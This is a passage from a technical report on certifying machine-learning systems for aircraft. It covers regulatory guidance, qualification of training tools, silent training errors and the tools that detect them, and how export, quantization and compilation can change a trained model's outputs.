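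The same paper distinguishes two proposals that could affect LM-03. NPA 2025-07, which EASA published in November 2025, would create detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, from June 2026, is guidance that also supports future rulemaking. EASA describes it as the last concept paper planned in its current roadmap. If the final text still has no means of compliance for LM-03, applicants will have to look for one in the rules or in ED-324.

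The FAA comes at the matter from the deployed system. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency has described to industry six characteristics that show whether a trained model can reliably meet its requirements:

- precision, or how closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data
- behaviour, both inside and outside the conditions for which the model is intended
- expected error, a statistical measure for predictions in use
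- level of confidence, a quantitative assessment of how good the outputs are
- sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- data completeness, or whether the data cover all valid input values

The FAA expects applicants to write requirements for each of these and to provide evidence that the deployed system meets them. Almost all of that evidence could come from the finished system, whatever software trained it. However, the list has the same limits as testing. It defines unintended behaviour as the model's output for inputs outside the intended conditions, so a rare fault inside those conditions would count only towards the expected error, and its effect there could be too small to notice.

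### How applicants have answered

In their 2022 analysis, Dmitriev and colleagues, from the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center, avoid much of the difficulty by placing training at system level, before software development begins. The trained model then enters the software project as low-level requirements, the detailed statements from which programmers write code. This is possible because a network consists of simple arithmetic that a programmer can implement directly. The precedent is model-based development, in which engineers hand over a diagram or simulation instead of a written specification.

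At level D, DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements, so engineers don't have to trace the weights or review them for accuracy. High-level requirements, such as a minimum detection rate, are still written as ordinary text, and engineers test the finished program against them. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a level D project can meet every applicable objective with existing standards and methods.

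They don't discuss DO-330 in that analysis, but if training comes before the software life cycle, as in their workflow, a developer can argue that the framework automates no process that DO-178C requires. The argument looks sound at level D, where the standard does not require low-level requirements to be checked, even when a person wrote them. From level C upwards, moving training outside the life cycle does not help, because the standard requires those checks and people cannot check millions of weights for accuracy and consistency.

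The sign study illustrates the difference with three uses for one network. The network would be level D as a spoken aid that reads signs to the pilot, level C as a monitor that can brake the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign, and level B or A as part of the navigation of a pilotless aircraft. The framework and the weights would be identical in all three, but the workflow would cover only the spoken aid. Dmitriev and colleagues report an average precision above 99 per cent against a requirement of 95 per cent. They present the small set of real images as a demonstration of the method, and a complete project would need many more.

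Two of the same researchers later proposed tool qualification as part of the remedy. In *Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development*, Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues (2023) compared machine learning workflows with the tool classes in DO-330 and in DO-200B, a standard for processing aeronautical data. They propose extending the qualification criteria for data-management and training tools, and using qualification to make up for some known gaps in verification. This reverses the reasoning behind the exemption, because the tool is qualified where engineers cannot verify its output well enough.

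The American example that has advanced furthest is Collins Aerospace's network for recommending cruising altitudes, which replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins gave the FAA a white paper on the network's design and operating conditions, training data, training process (including the tools and the choice of parameters), and test results. Collins and the FAA then recorded an agreed means of compliance in an approved Issue Paper, the document the FAA uses to settle questions that existing guidance does not cover. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not mention any qualification of the training tools in their account.

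This precedent may be hard to extend to other networks. The pilot remains in charge and the function is level D. The altitude network also replaces an existing algorithm, so engineers could presumably run that algorithm on as many new inputs as they liked and compare the answers. A test with 300,000 cases would then take mainly computing time, and the correct answers would not come from the training framework. The verified-output argument is considerably weaker for a network that reads signs, because people have to spend time collecting pictures and reliable labels.

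### Which tools to qualify instead

If the framework is exempt because tests verify its output, the program that runs the tests and calculates the score is the tool that most needs qualification. An error there could make a bad model look acceptable, and few later checks would be likely to reveal it. As a verification tool, the program would need only TQL-5 at levels C and D. The user could qualify the sign study's scoring program with a few dozen invented detections, for which an engineer can work out the right score by hand. Some would overlap the correct box by 49 per cent and some by 51, some would name the wrong class of sign, and some would report a sign where there was none.

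Automated assessment schemes make such programs more important. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) combines manual ratings with the percentage of automated checks passed to give a score out of 100. A score of 90 or more earns the label "optimal assurance". The automated checks cover data quality and the model's performance and robustness, so a checker that wrongly passed a flawed data set would raise the final score.

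Among the data tools, a labelling or image-generating program can put the same error into the training set and the test set, as the box example showed. A program that divides the data can put copies of one picture in both sets, which makes the test easier than it should be. These tools fit the DO-178C criteria badly. A label is not part of the airborne software, so a strict reading would not class the labelling program as a tool that can insert an error, even though its mistakes affect the weights. IEC 61508 handles this better because its strictest class includes tools that contribute indirectly to the executable code. If the data tools are unqualified, people need to check a sample of their output by hand, particularly the labels in the test set.

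Engineers also need to consider tools that change the model after its last full test. If they test only the trained model, no test covers what the exporter, the quantization tool and the model compiler do to it afterwards. If they rerun the full test set on the target hardware, the same argument applies to these tools as to the framework, with the same limits on what passing the tests can show.

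## What goes wrong in training software, and what detects it?

Users have to find a framework's faults whether or not it needs qualification, and some faults are much easier to notice than others. A crash stops the run and usually leaves an error message. Other faults disturb the loss during training, for example by making it jump or stop falling. Silent errors are the hardest to notice because training continues and the loss falls as usual, even though the model is worse than it should be or differs from the one the engineers specified.

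*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) classifies failures slightly differently, calling them explicit if error messages and faulty machines reveal the source and implicit if they don't. A run that hangs is an implicit failure because the cause is unknown, even though the run has visibly stopped.

Research on silent errors began with bug reports. In *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021), Tambon and colleagues gathered 1,168 closed issues about Keras, TensorFlow's high-level interface, and found 77 reproducible silent bugs that affected users' programs. That is about 7 per cent of the issues, but the true share may be higher because people report only the bugs they notice.

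*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collects 88 silent errors with known causes, mostly from the issue pages of popular libraries. User code caused 32 per cent and the framework another 32 per cent. Mathematical routines and hardware caused 12 per cent each, compilers 8 per cent and other factors 4 per cent. The sample consists of well-documented cases, so the percentages are only a rough guide. If they are typical, a perfect framework would prevent about a third of silent errors.

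In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Amazon tested three frameworks on five newly released language models (networks that predict text) instead of waiting for fault reports. They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed the checks for stable training. New models use parts that few people have trained before, so a small avionics network built from standard operations would probably run into fewer problems.

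### Why the loss can fall when training is wrong

The loss measures how well the model fits the examples it receives, so the loss can fall even if the examples are wrong. In one framework, the software that selects which words count towards the loss left out the marker that ends a reply, so the model learned everything else but never learned to stop.

Rounding can also silently cancel weight updates. Bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, keeps only 8 significant binary digits, so neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If each training step tries to change a weight of 0.02 by 0.000005, the result rounds back to 0.02 every time. Wen and colleagues found a configuration with a learning rate of 0.000005 in which the loss looked normal, but 92 per cent of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step did not.

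Another framework transposed some weight matrices when it loaded a released model, swapping their rows and columns. The matrices were square, so their dimensions still matched and the program did not fail. The run started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48. The loss then fell, and the run passed the checks for stable training because they did not test the starting loss.

### How BLOOM's copies drifted apart

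In 2022 Hugging Face trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. Jiang and colleagues reconstruct a silent error in that run.

The model was too large for one GPU, so the software split its big layers among several, a technique called tensor parallelism. Each GPU kept a full copy of the normalization layers, which rescale values between the big layers and hold less than 1 per cent of the weights. These copies had to stay identical.

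Before updating the weights at each step, the optimizer applied gradient clipping, which shrinks gradients that are too large. The optimizer came from DeepSpeed, a library for distributed training, and a bug made it clip the gradients of the unsplit layers on the first GPU only. If clipping divided these gradients by four, for example, the first GPU used gradients a quarter the size of those on the other GPUs. The copies of these layers therefore received different updates and drifted apart.

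Training produced no error message, and the loss looked normal. The damage would have appeared only when someone merged the pieces into a single model, because the merged model can have only one version of each normalization layer. The developers found the fault after ten days, while investigating something else, and spent nine more days merging the weights and limiting the effects.

Jiang and colleagues reproduced the fault in a small language model. Merging the model's weights changed the test loss by 2.7 per cent after 2,000 steps and by 4.7 per cent after 4,000. The finished BLOOM's test score would have reflected this kind of damage, but nobody had a correctly trained BLOOM to compare it with.

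### When the processor is faulty

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error. According to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), it can bypass error-correcting codes, the extra bits that let a computer detect and repair damaged data. Large training runs are more exposed because they use more processors for longer.

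A defective chip can produce errors repeatedly, unlike a one-time bit flip from cosmic radiation. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes most corruption in large runs to hidden defects that appear only under certain conditions or after long stress. The study used real machines that a production fleet's management system had flagged as unhealthy. The 2026 study simulated intermittent faults instead, because training on faulty hardware is rarely practical and hard to control. It found that a fault in one place can seriously corrupt training, and that the effects depend on which bit, routine and stage of computation the fault affects.

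The damage from a flipped bit depends on which bit it is. If a fault flips the lowest bit of 0.5, stored as a 32-bit number, the value changes by about 0.00000006, which is no worse than rounding. If it flips the highest bit of the exponent, the value becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and the run will probably fail visibly. The silent errors that matter most lie between these extremes. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) studies permanent defects that show up intermittently and slightly disturb gradients and weights. *TrainSDC* (2026) examines whether a corrupted value fades or persists in later updates, and proposes a defence that kept training close to fault-free results when faults were sparse.

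Manufacturers' health checks miss some defective machines. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found 21 defective machines at ByteDance that had passed the diagnostics run before training, and confirmed the faults with stress tests. Calculating a failure rate would require the size of the fleet, but the finding means that a framework could pass all its qualification tests and still produce wrong weights on one bad chip. An applicant therefore needs evidence about the particular run that produced the delivered model.

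### Rules that should hold during training

One way to get such evidence is to monitor training invariants, which are rules that should hold throughout a run. For BLOOM, one rule was that all copies of an unsplit layer must be equal. Jiang and colleagues' system, TrainCheck, learns invariants from programs believed to be correct. It records the programs' function calls and model states, proposes relations from a set of templates, and works out the conditions under which each holds. It then checks a new run against the invariants.

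TrainCheck learned the rule that BLOOM's training violated from a two-GPU example. In a reproduction of the fault, clipping first took effect in the second step and TrainCheck raised an alarm in the third. It detected 18 of 20 reproduced errors within one step of the cause, while three methods that monitored the loss, accuracy and similar signals together detected only two. Its false alarm rate was below 2 per cent when it learned from five or six similar programs, but in one case rules from a less similar program produced 100 violations, 48 of them irrelevant. TrainCheck usually slowed training by less than 2 per cent.

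TrainCheck missed a step-counting error that ended a run too early and a fault in the code that saves the model. It also can't monitor what happens inside routines written in lower-level languages. Because it learns its rules from example programs, it could learn faulty behaviour as a rule if all the examples shared the same fault.

Simpler checks can run before training starts. *torchtest2* (2026) describes a set of them for PyTorch and evaluates them by planting silent bugs in healthy models. A related tool, The Deep Checker, checks the initial loss. If the untrained digit network gave all ten digits the same probability, the usual classification loss would be ln 10, or about 2.3, so a very different starting value would need an explanation. Comparing the initial loss with this expected value would have exposed the transposed matrices.

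### Checking gradients and comparing implementations

Engineers can check a gradient by changing one weight slightly and measuring the effect on the loss:

∂L/∂w ≈ [*L*(*w* + *ε*) − *L*(*w* − *ε*)] / 2*ε*

If the framework's gradient disagrees by more than rounding can explain, the backward pass is probably wrong. But the check uses the framework's own loss, so it cannot detect an error in that loss. For example, both sides of the formula would still agree if the reply marker were left out.

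Differential testing avoids this by running the same model in two implementations and comparing the results. Wen and colleagues train one step in the framework and one in the model's original code, which runs on an ordinary processor in 32-bit precision. For each group of weights they compute

*s* = ‖*g* − *g*ref‖ / ‖*g*ref‖

where *g* is the framework's gradient and *g*ref is the reference gradient. The group fails if *s* exceeds four times the measured noise, taken as the larger of the variation between repeated runs and the effect of lower precision. In their calibration, runs without known defects reached 3.44 times the noise, and failing steps with known defects started at 4.35 times. The limit of four separated the two, but not by much, and a smaller defect could fall below it.

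A comparison also misses errors that both sides share. Wen and colleagues cite a case in which comparing CPU and GPU results missed 30 of 31 silent bugs that another tool had found. Their own gradient comparison cannot detect a bug in the original code if the framework runs the same code. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) classes such testing as empirical rather than formal evidence of equivalence, since it covers only the cases tested.

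### Repeating a run bit for bit

Exact comparison removes the need for a tolerance, which can hide small errors. Zhou and colleagues describe a ByteDance run on about a thousand GPUs that triggered an alert after more than 3,000 steps. Experts spent five days changing settings without finding the cause. The cause was a race condition, an error that depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first, and it had corrupted a few numbers on one GPU. When the buggy run first diverged from a correct one, their losses differed by only 0.00001.

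OpGuard compares two such runs by reducing the values at each boundary between operations to a short fingerprint and finding the first place where the fingerprints differ. Engineers estimated that OpGuard would have cut the five days to 15 minutes. The faulty routine was part of PyTorch and had contained the bug for seven years, so long use is weak evidence that a training library is correct.

To repeat a training run exactly, engineers have to fix the random numbers, the order of the data, the choice of kernels and the order in which GPUs combine their sums. If they start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run, they also have to restore the complete training state. These restrictions can rule out faster routines, and a library upgrade can stop the results from matching. Google made training of its PaLM language model exactly repeatable by tightly controlling the whole hardware and software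 stack, which few other organizations do. OpGuard controls less, but checking every operation still makes training 1.8 to 1.95 times slower. A lighter mode that checks only for faulty hardware adds about 1 per cent or less to training time.

Repeating a training run also takes computing time. A second BLOOM run would have taken nearly a million GPU-hours. Zhou and colleagues therefore often replay a run from a checkpoint or on fewer machines, but this can remove the cause of the fault. One fault appeared on 1,024 machines but not in a replay on 512, because the faulty machine was not among them.

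*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduces the computation needed by having the trainer record fingerprints and a verifier replay occasional parts of the run. The method is meant for cases where the verifier does not trust the trainer, and is less suited to detecting rare accidents. If a hardware fault corrupted one step in 1,000, a replay of 100 random steps would include a corrupted one with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent.

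Even a perfect match between two runs' fingerprints shows only that the runs did the same thing. BLOOM's clipping bug was deterministic, so a second run with the same optimizer would have made the same mistake at every step and produced the same fingerprints. A comparison with a different optimizer could have revealed the bug, but engineers would still have had to decide which optimizer was right.

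### Proving that the work was divided correctly

For one class of fault, a proof can replace the comparison of runs. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, start from two computational graphs. One defines the training step as if a single device performed it, and the other describes how many GPUs share the work. The aim is to prove that

*g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every input *x*

where *f* is the single-device definition and *g* is the distributed plan.

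Suppose two GPUs each hold half of a layer's weights and compute one part of the sum *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂. If the plan leaves out the step that adds the parts, one GPU continues with *x*₁*w*₁ alone. TrainVerify treats the inputs and weights as symbols and uses an automated solver to look for values that would make the two graphs give different results. To keep this manageable, it divides the graphs into stages and shrinks the arrays. Lu and colleagues prove that, for the kinds of operation they consider, if the graphs give the same results on the small arrays, they also do so on the full-sized ones.

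TrainVerify took eight hours to verify the plan for a Llama 3 model with 405 billion weights, and nine hours for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion. It also detected all 14 real bugs that the researchers recreated in a smaller model's plan, each within a minute.

TrainVerify's proof depends on the single-device definition being right. The proof uses exact arithmetic, so it does not cover rounding. Nor does it cover memory buffers, GPU routines or faulty chips. Programmers rewrote 40 operations by hand in symbolic form, and a mistake in any of them could undermine the result. TrainVerify would probably not have found the BLOOM bug, because its current version replaces the optimizer with a simplified update.

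### What a qualification file could contain

A TQL-5 file only has to cover the functions the project uses. For a project that trained the digit network on one GPU, these could be eleven operations, one optimizer and one number format. The project would not use tensor parallelism, so BLOOM's fault could not occur. The tests might be modeled on Wen and colleagues' checks, because each check has a reference that does not come from the code under test.

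| What the framework must do | Reference | Rule for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Run with the declared library versions | The framework's own declarations | Exact match |
| Load every saved weight | The original file | Exact match, after filling memory with invalid values to expose omissions |
| Update the weights as specified | A recalculation in higher precision | Exact or within rounding limits, and the check must catch a planted error |
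| Compute the right gradients in every setting used | A separate implementation | Error at most four times the measured noise |
| Resume from the saved state | The state at the time of saving | Identical bits |

The file would also need an analysis of the framework's known problems. It would need records from the training run that produced the delivered weights, including any broken invariants and the results of hardware checks. The checking programs might need qualification too. At Amazon, a coding agent chooses and runs the checks, but it cannot change the rules for passing, and a person confirms each problem it reports.

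This would be a reasonable basis for a narrow TQL-5 claim, such as one about the stability of training. It would not satisfy TQL-1 or TQL-2, which apply to a tool that could insert errors into level A or B software. Lu and colleagues describe the training stack as running to millions of lines of Python, C and CUDA code. The code review and coverage measurement at TQL-1 would be very hard at that size. The stack also changes quickly. Of Amazon's 61 problems, 27 came from the frameworks' dependencies, which separate teams release on their own schedules. A project could freeze one version, but it would then have to do without later corrections or analyse the effect of each one.

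Closed numerical libraries are harder to qualify because only the vendor can supply evidence about their design. DO-330's rule on testing external components would also be hard to meet, since cuDNN does not always use the same routine for the same operation.

The last obstacle is that nobody has written complete requirements for a general framework. Mathematics defines what a convolution should compute, but the requirements must also cover rounding, abnormal inputs and every combination of settings. Wen and colleagues often use a model's released code as the reference instead. One of their five models had no suitable code, so their gradient check was inconclusive for its layers.

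A developer who needed TQL-2 might do better to write a small training program for an ordinary processor. The digit network needs 275,000 multiplications per image, or about 825,000 with the backward pass included. Ten passes through 60,000 images would take about eight minutes at a billion multiplications a second. The runway-scale detector in Cima and colleagues' estimate needs millions of times as much work per image, so the same training would take decades.

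## How can conversion, quantization and compilation change a trained model?

Several programs rewrite the model between training and flight, so a correct training run alone does not determine what the aircraft will compute. Most of these steps should preserve the mathematical function and change only how a processor evaluates it, but quantization deliberately changes the function. If the output differs afterwards, an engineer has to determine whether the cause is a fault, rounding or the intended loss of precision.

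### Exporting the graph

*Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) divides ONNX conversion into five stages. The converter loads the model, replaces the framework's operations with ONNX ones, optimizes the graph, writes the file and checks the result.

A model can lose some of its behavior as early as the loading step. A PyTorch model is a program, and exporters commonly get a graph from it by tracing, which means running the program on an example input and recording every operation it performs. Suppose the program brightens an image only if it is dark. If the engineer supplies a bright example, the recorded graph has no brightening step, so the converted model won't brighten dark images. The digit network has no branches that depend on the input, so tracing would record it correctly.

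In the second stage, one operation may become several. PyTorch has a function that returns the largest value in each row and its position, while ONNX needs one operator for the value and another for the position. The converter's developer has to know exactly what the original function does in unusual cases, such as when two values are equal. Jajal and colleagues examined 200 closed bug reports about the PyTorch and TensorFlow converters and located 148 of the faults in this stage.

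The exporter also has to switch the model from training to inference. Besides dropout, Cima and colleagues mention batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values using their average and spread. It takes these statistics from the current batch of images during training, but should use stored ones in service. If the exporter left batch normalization in training mode, an image's output would depend on which other images the runtime processed with it.

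### Preparing the input

The exported graph usually takes an already prepared image as input, so developers have to rewrite the preparation code for the aircraft. They can easily swap the red and blue channels by mistake, as in the earlier example of the airport signs, because most image software stores red first but OpenCV, a widely used library, stores blue first.

Differences in resizing are less obvious. Suppose a program uses linear interpolation to shrink a row of four pixels, with brightness 10, 20, 30 and 40, to two pixels. If it samples at the centre of each new pixel, it gets 15 and 35. If it samples at the first and third old pixels, it gets 10 and 30. Programmers use both conventions. On a smooth image, the difference shifts the picture by half an original pixel. On fine stripes of 0, 255, 0 and 255, the first convention gives an even grey and the second gives solid black.

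A compiler bug can change a model's answers by substituting the wrong interpolation method. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProCerDCL*, studied a network that resamples its input image before recognizing a handwritten digit. The compiler, Torch-TensorRT, silently replaced linear interpolation with nearest-neighbour sampling, which copies the closest pixel. This changed the network's answer on 52 of 10,000 test images. With the bug fixed, the compiled and original models agreed on all 10,000. The original model was 99.0 per cent accurate, and the bug could have lowered that by at most about half a percentage point, which an engineer might easily accept as a normal effect of conversion.

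### Rewriting the graph

Constant folding means calculating in advance whatever does not depend on the input, such as replacing 20 × 3 × 2 with 120. An optimizer can use the same idea to remove batch normalization. In service, normalization multiplies each value by a fixed number *a* and adds a fixed number *c*, so if it follows a convolution with weight *w*,

*a*(*wx*) + *c* = (*aw*)*x* + *c*

The optimizer stores *aw* as the new weight and deletes the normalization step. The original and optimized calculations are equal in exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds them differently.

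Operator fusion runs neighbouring operations in a single routine, without writing the intermediate results to memory. If the fused routine keeps those results in a more precise format than the one they would have been stored in, its output differs slightly from the original and may well be more accurate.

Cima and colleagues think it may be easy to prove that such changes to the graph preserve the model, and they suggest that a developer could qualify the tool that makes the changes. They expect that more work will be needed when a library chooses among several routines for the same operation.

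One family of fast convolution routines, named after Shmuel Winograd, shows why. Take four neighbouring inputs *d*₀ to *d*₃ and a filter with three weights, *g*₀ to *g*₂. The direct method needs six multiplications for two outputs, while Winograd's needs four. It calculates the first output as

(*d*₀ − *d*₂)*g*₀ + (*d*₁ + *d*₂)(*g*₀ + *g*₁ + *g*₂)/2 + (*d*₂ − *d*₁)(*g*₀ − *g*₁ + *g*₂)/2

This simplifies to the ordinary sum *d*₀*g*₀ + *d*₁*g*₁ + *d*₂*g*₂, but on the way it combines inputs that the direct method keeps apart. Let the inputs be 0, 4,096, 1 and 0, and the weights 1, 0 and 1. The right answer is 1. In a 16-bit format with 11 significant binary digits, 4,096 + 1 rounds to 4,096 and 1 − 4,096 rounds to −4,096, so the small input disappears from both brackets. The formula then gives 0 or −1, depending on the order in which the processor adds the three terms. I chose these numbers

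 to make the effect obvious, and libraries can limit it by adding in 32 bits.

### Storing weights in eight bits

Symmetric 8-bit quantization replaces each weight *w* with a whole number *q* between −127 and 127:

*s* = max|*w*| / 127

*q* = clip(round(*w*/*s*), −127, 127)

The scale *s* is the size of one step, and the runtime treats the weight as *s* · *q*. Rounding can move a weight by up to half a step. Clipping changes values below −127 to −127 and values above 127 to 127. This scale clips no weights, but engineers sometimes choose a smaller *s*, which gives most weights finer steps but clips a few large ones.

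Suppose a layer has the two weights 2.54 and 0.05. The scale is 2.54/127 = 0.02, so the first weight is exactly 127 steps and the second is 2.5 steps. The formula calls for the nearest whole number, but 2 and 3 are equally near. Floating-point hardware by default rounds such ties to the even neighbour, which is 2, while the standard rounding function in the C language rounds them away from zero, to 3. Suppose also that the layer answers "yes" if its score is positive, and that its input is (−0.018, 1):

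| Second weight | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (exact) | 2.54 × (−0.018) + 0.05 ≈ +0.004 | yes |
| 0.04 (ties to even) | 2.54 × (−0.018) + 0.04 ≈ −0.006 | no |
| 0.06 (ties away from zero) | 2.54 × (−0.018) + 0.06 ≈ +0.014 | yes |

Two runtimes that follow the same recipe therefore disagree on the class, and neither contains a programming error.

The formula for the step size also varies. Cima and colleagues divide the whole range by 255, which here makes the step 5.08/255, or about 0.0199. The second weight is then about 2.51 steps and rounds to 3 under either rounding rule. The first becomes 127.5 steps and rounds to 128, which does not fit in a signed 8-bit number, so the software clips it to 127. Specifying only "symmetric 8-bit quantization" therefore does not determine the stored weights.

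Exact rounding ties are rare among trained weights, because the weights have many digits, but common in runtimes that do all their arithmetic in whole numbers. When such a runtime divides by 16 and rounds, one whole number in 16 produces a tie.

Rewriting a model before quantizing it can increase the quantization error. Suppose two channels of a convolution both have weights up to 0.5, and folding the normalization into the weights multiplies those in the first channel by 10 and those in the second by 0.1. The weights now reach 5 and 0.05. A shared scale of 5/127, or about 0.039, leaves the second channel with only the integers −1, 0 and 1. Giving each channel its own scale avoids this, but the converter and the runtime must both support it.

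Activations, the values passed between layers, are harder to quantize because they depend on the input. Dynamic quantization calculates a new scale for every input, which takes time. Static quantization fixes the scale in advance. Engineers run the unquantized model on a calibration set, a sample of typical inputs, and record how large the activations become. If they reach 6 in calibration, the scale is about 0.047 and rounding moves an activation by at most 0.024. If an image in service produces an activation of 9, the runtime clips it to 6, an error of 3. A calibration set without night images could therefore cause large errors at night, even if the training set had many.

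When a model is quantized after training, its weights can't adjust to these losses. In quantization-aware training, the framework simulates the rounding and clipping during training, so the weights can adjust, and tests of the trained model already include most of the loss. Cima and colleagues still expect such a model to perform somewhat worse than an unquantized one. The simulation also has to match the target hardware. If the framework rounds ties to even and the aircraft's runtime rounds them away from zero, the two can produce different outputs.

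### What the compiler and the processor add

The compiler decides the order of the additions and which processor instructions carry them out. Many processors can multiply and add in one instruction that rounds only once. Suppose a decimal computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. With separate instructions it rounds 1.0201 to 1.02 and gets 0, but with the combined instruction it gets 0.0001. A compiler that starts using the combined instruction usually makes the result more accurate, but also different from the one the engineers tested.

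Adding integers involves no rounding, but the sum can become too large for the format that stores it. The product of two 8-bit values can reach 16,129, and a signed 16-bit number holds at most 32,767, so adding three such products can overflow it. The digit network's first linear layer adds 576 products, which could total about 9.3 million, so it needs a 32-bit sum.

The number of images processed together can also change a model's answers. TensorRT, NVIDIA's inference compiler, selects its routines according to this batch size. Li and colleagues ran a small digit-recognition network on 25,088 noisy images, first in batches of 256 and then one at a time, and four answers changed.

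Some hardware-related faults can be found without the target hardware. In *Exploring Robustness of Image Recognition Models on Hardware Accelerators*, Louloudakis, Gibson and Cano planted faults in compiled image models and ran them on several devices. Faults in the layers, the input or the arithmetic types badly damaged the results or crashed the model, consistently across devices. A test on a workstation could expose such a fault before anyone installs the model in an aircraft.

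### Crashes and silent errors

As in training, silent errors are the dangerous ones, and estimates of how common they are depend heavily on what the researchers count.

Jajal and colleagues sorted their 200 converter bug reports by symptom and compared them with the reports about model loading in Shen and colleagues' earlier study of compilers. In *DeltaNN* (2023), Louloudakis and colleagues converted image recognition models between frameworks and compared the labels the models produced before and after conversion.

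| What the researchers counted | Crashes | Silent wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| 200 bug reports about ONNX converters | 56% | 33% |
| 359 bug reports about compilers' model loaders | 63% | 28% |
| 36 conversions between frameworks | 31% | 42% |

The first two rows describe reported bugs, so they don't measure how often conversions fail, and like the framework bug reports they probably understate silent errors. The third row does give a failure rate. Of the 25 conversions that finished, 15 changed some labels, and the worst changed every label. *DeltaNN* traced one of these cases to weights that the conversion had altered. Louloudakis and colleagues later built a system that locates and repairs such faults.

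Jajal and colleagues found far fewer problems when they converted popular Hugging Face models to ONNX. Only 20 real models, about 1 per cent, gave different outputs after conversion. The difference is plausible because export to ONNX is widely used, while conversion directly between frameworks may involve several less-tested tools. They also tested each real model only on the sample inputs its owner supplied, so they could have missed faults that other inputs would trigger.

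Converters did worse on unusual models. Jajal and colleagues generated 3,544 artificial networks from valid operations, and 320 of them, or 9 per cent, converted and ran but gave different outputs than the originals. No single operation explained the differences, but 312 of the 320 contained a sequence of operations that also appeared in another failing network and never in a correctly converted one. The converters' test suites contained very few of these sequences. A developer could check whether the sequences in an avionics network appear in the converter's tests, and add tests for those that do not.

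Incompatible software versions and interfaces caused many crashes but few of the 65 silent errors, in which the converter produced a wrong model. Type problems, such as a tensor in the wrong number format, caused 30 of the 65, and errors in the converter's algorithms caused another 13. The TensorFlow converter had three times as many algorithmic errors as the PyTorch converter. Jajal and colleagues suspect this is because the ONNX team maintains the TensorFlow converter, while PyTorch's own engineers maintain theirs.

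These percentages also depend on how large a difference counts as an error. Jajal and colleagues used a limit of 0.0000001. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 1 are further apart than that, so some of the reported mismatches may be harmless rounding. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) uses a limit of 0.001, ten thousand times larger, to decide whether a compiler has a bug. It cites a study in which crashes made up 59 per cent of compiler bugs.

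Research on real models suggests that optimization alone rarely changes an answer on ordinary images. In *DeltaNN*, changing the compiler's optimization level altered no labels. Bugs can be much more damaging. Li and colleagues describe a second Torch-TensorRT fault, which miscompiled a linear layer in a network that processes an image in small windows. The fault changed 1,942 of 10,000 answers, compared with three in a version that avoided it. Older conversions were less reliable. *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment* (2019) found an obvious loss of accuracy when the same weights were moved from one framework to another.

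### Average error and the decision boundary

Conversion can change many of a model's answers without changing its accuracy. If it turns 50 right answers into wrong ones and 50 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy stays the same, but the original and converted models disagree on 100 images. *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that converted models had almost the same accuracy as the originals, but it also counted images whose label changed, because even a negligible error in the output can change the label.

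The answers that change lie near a decision boundary, where the best two scores nearly tie. If an answer changes but no score moves by more than *e*, the best two scores were within 2*e* of each other. In the rounding example, each runtime's score is wrong by exactly 0.01 for every input whose second value is 1, but the runtimes disagree only when the first value lies between about −0.0236 and −0.0157. If the first value is spread evenly between −1 and 1, that is 0.4 per cent of inputs. The average error does not indicate where those inputs are or how often the aircraft will encounter them.

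Li and colleagues measured the same effect in a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They altered the weights of one layer to imitate a constant that a compiler had folded wrongly. A 2 per cent error in the weights changed none of 1,000 test predictions, a 20 per cent error changed one, and a 120 per cent error changed 18.

They then added random noise to the images, which moved some of them close to a boundary, and counted how often the compiled model changed its answer while the original stayed correct. This happened in about 2.5 of 10,000 noisy images when there was no planted fault. The 2 per cent error raised the rate by half, and the 120 per cent error raised it to 380 in 10,000. The noisy images therefore revealed a fault that 1,000 ordinary test images had missed, but measuring such small rates took four million noisy images per setting.

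Li and colleagues also tested compilers without planted faults, using 840 image-compiler pairs. For 817 pairs, the evidence supported the claim that the compiled and original models disagreed on at most one noisy image in 1,000. Four pairs failed and 19 were inconclusive. In a smaller experiment with half as much noise, every image met a stricter limit of one disagreement in 10,000, as one would expect if most disagreements occur near a boundary.

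Testing with noise around only a few images can still miss a serious fault. Li and colleagues tested the windowed network on the neighbourhoods of 30 images, and the rate of disagreement ranged from zero to 99 per cent depending on the image. The faulty version passed the test for three of the images, so an engineer who tested only those three would have approved a model that gave a different answer on almost a fifth of the full test set.

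## What must be shown before the deployed model counts as the trained model?

When training ends, engineers have a set of results about the trained model, such as its accuracy on the test set and its behaviour with a noisy sensor. But the aircraft will run the inference model. If the engineers want the results to count for the aircraft, they have to claim that the two models are the same, which can mean at least four things:

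- Identical bits: given the same input, both models produce exactly the same output numbers.
- Outputs within a tolerance: no output number differs by more than a stated amount.
- The same decisions: both models choose the same class or action, even if the scores behind the choice differ.
- The same performance: both models do equally well on the test set.

Suppose a network detects "do not enter" signs at an airport and brakes the aircraft when its score exceeds 0.5. The engineers set a tolerance of 0.03 and test four pictures.

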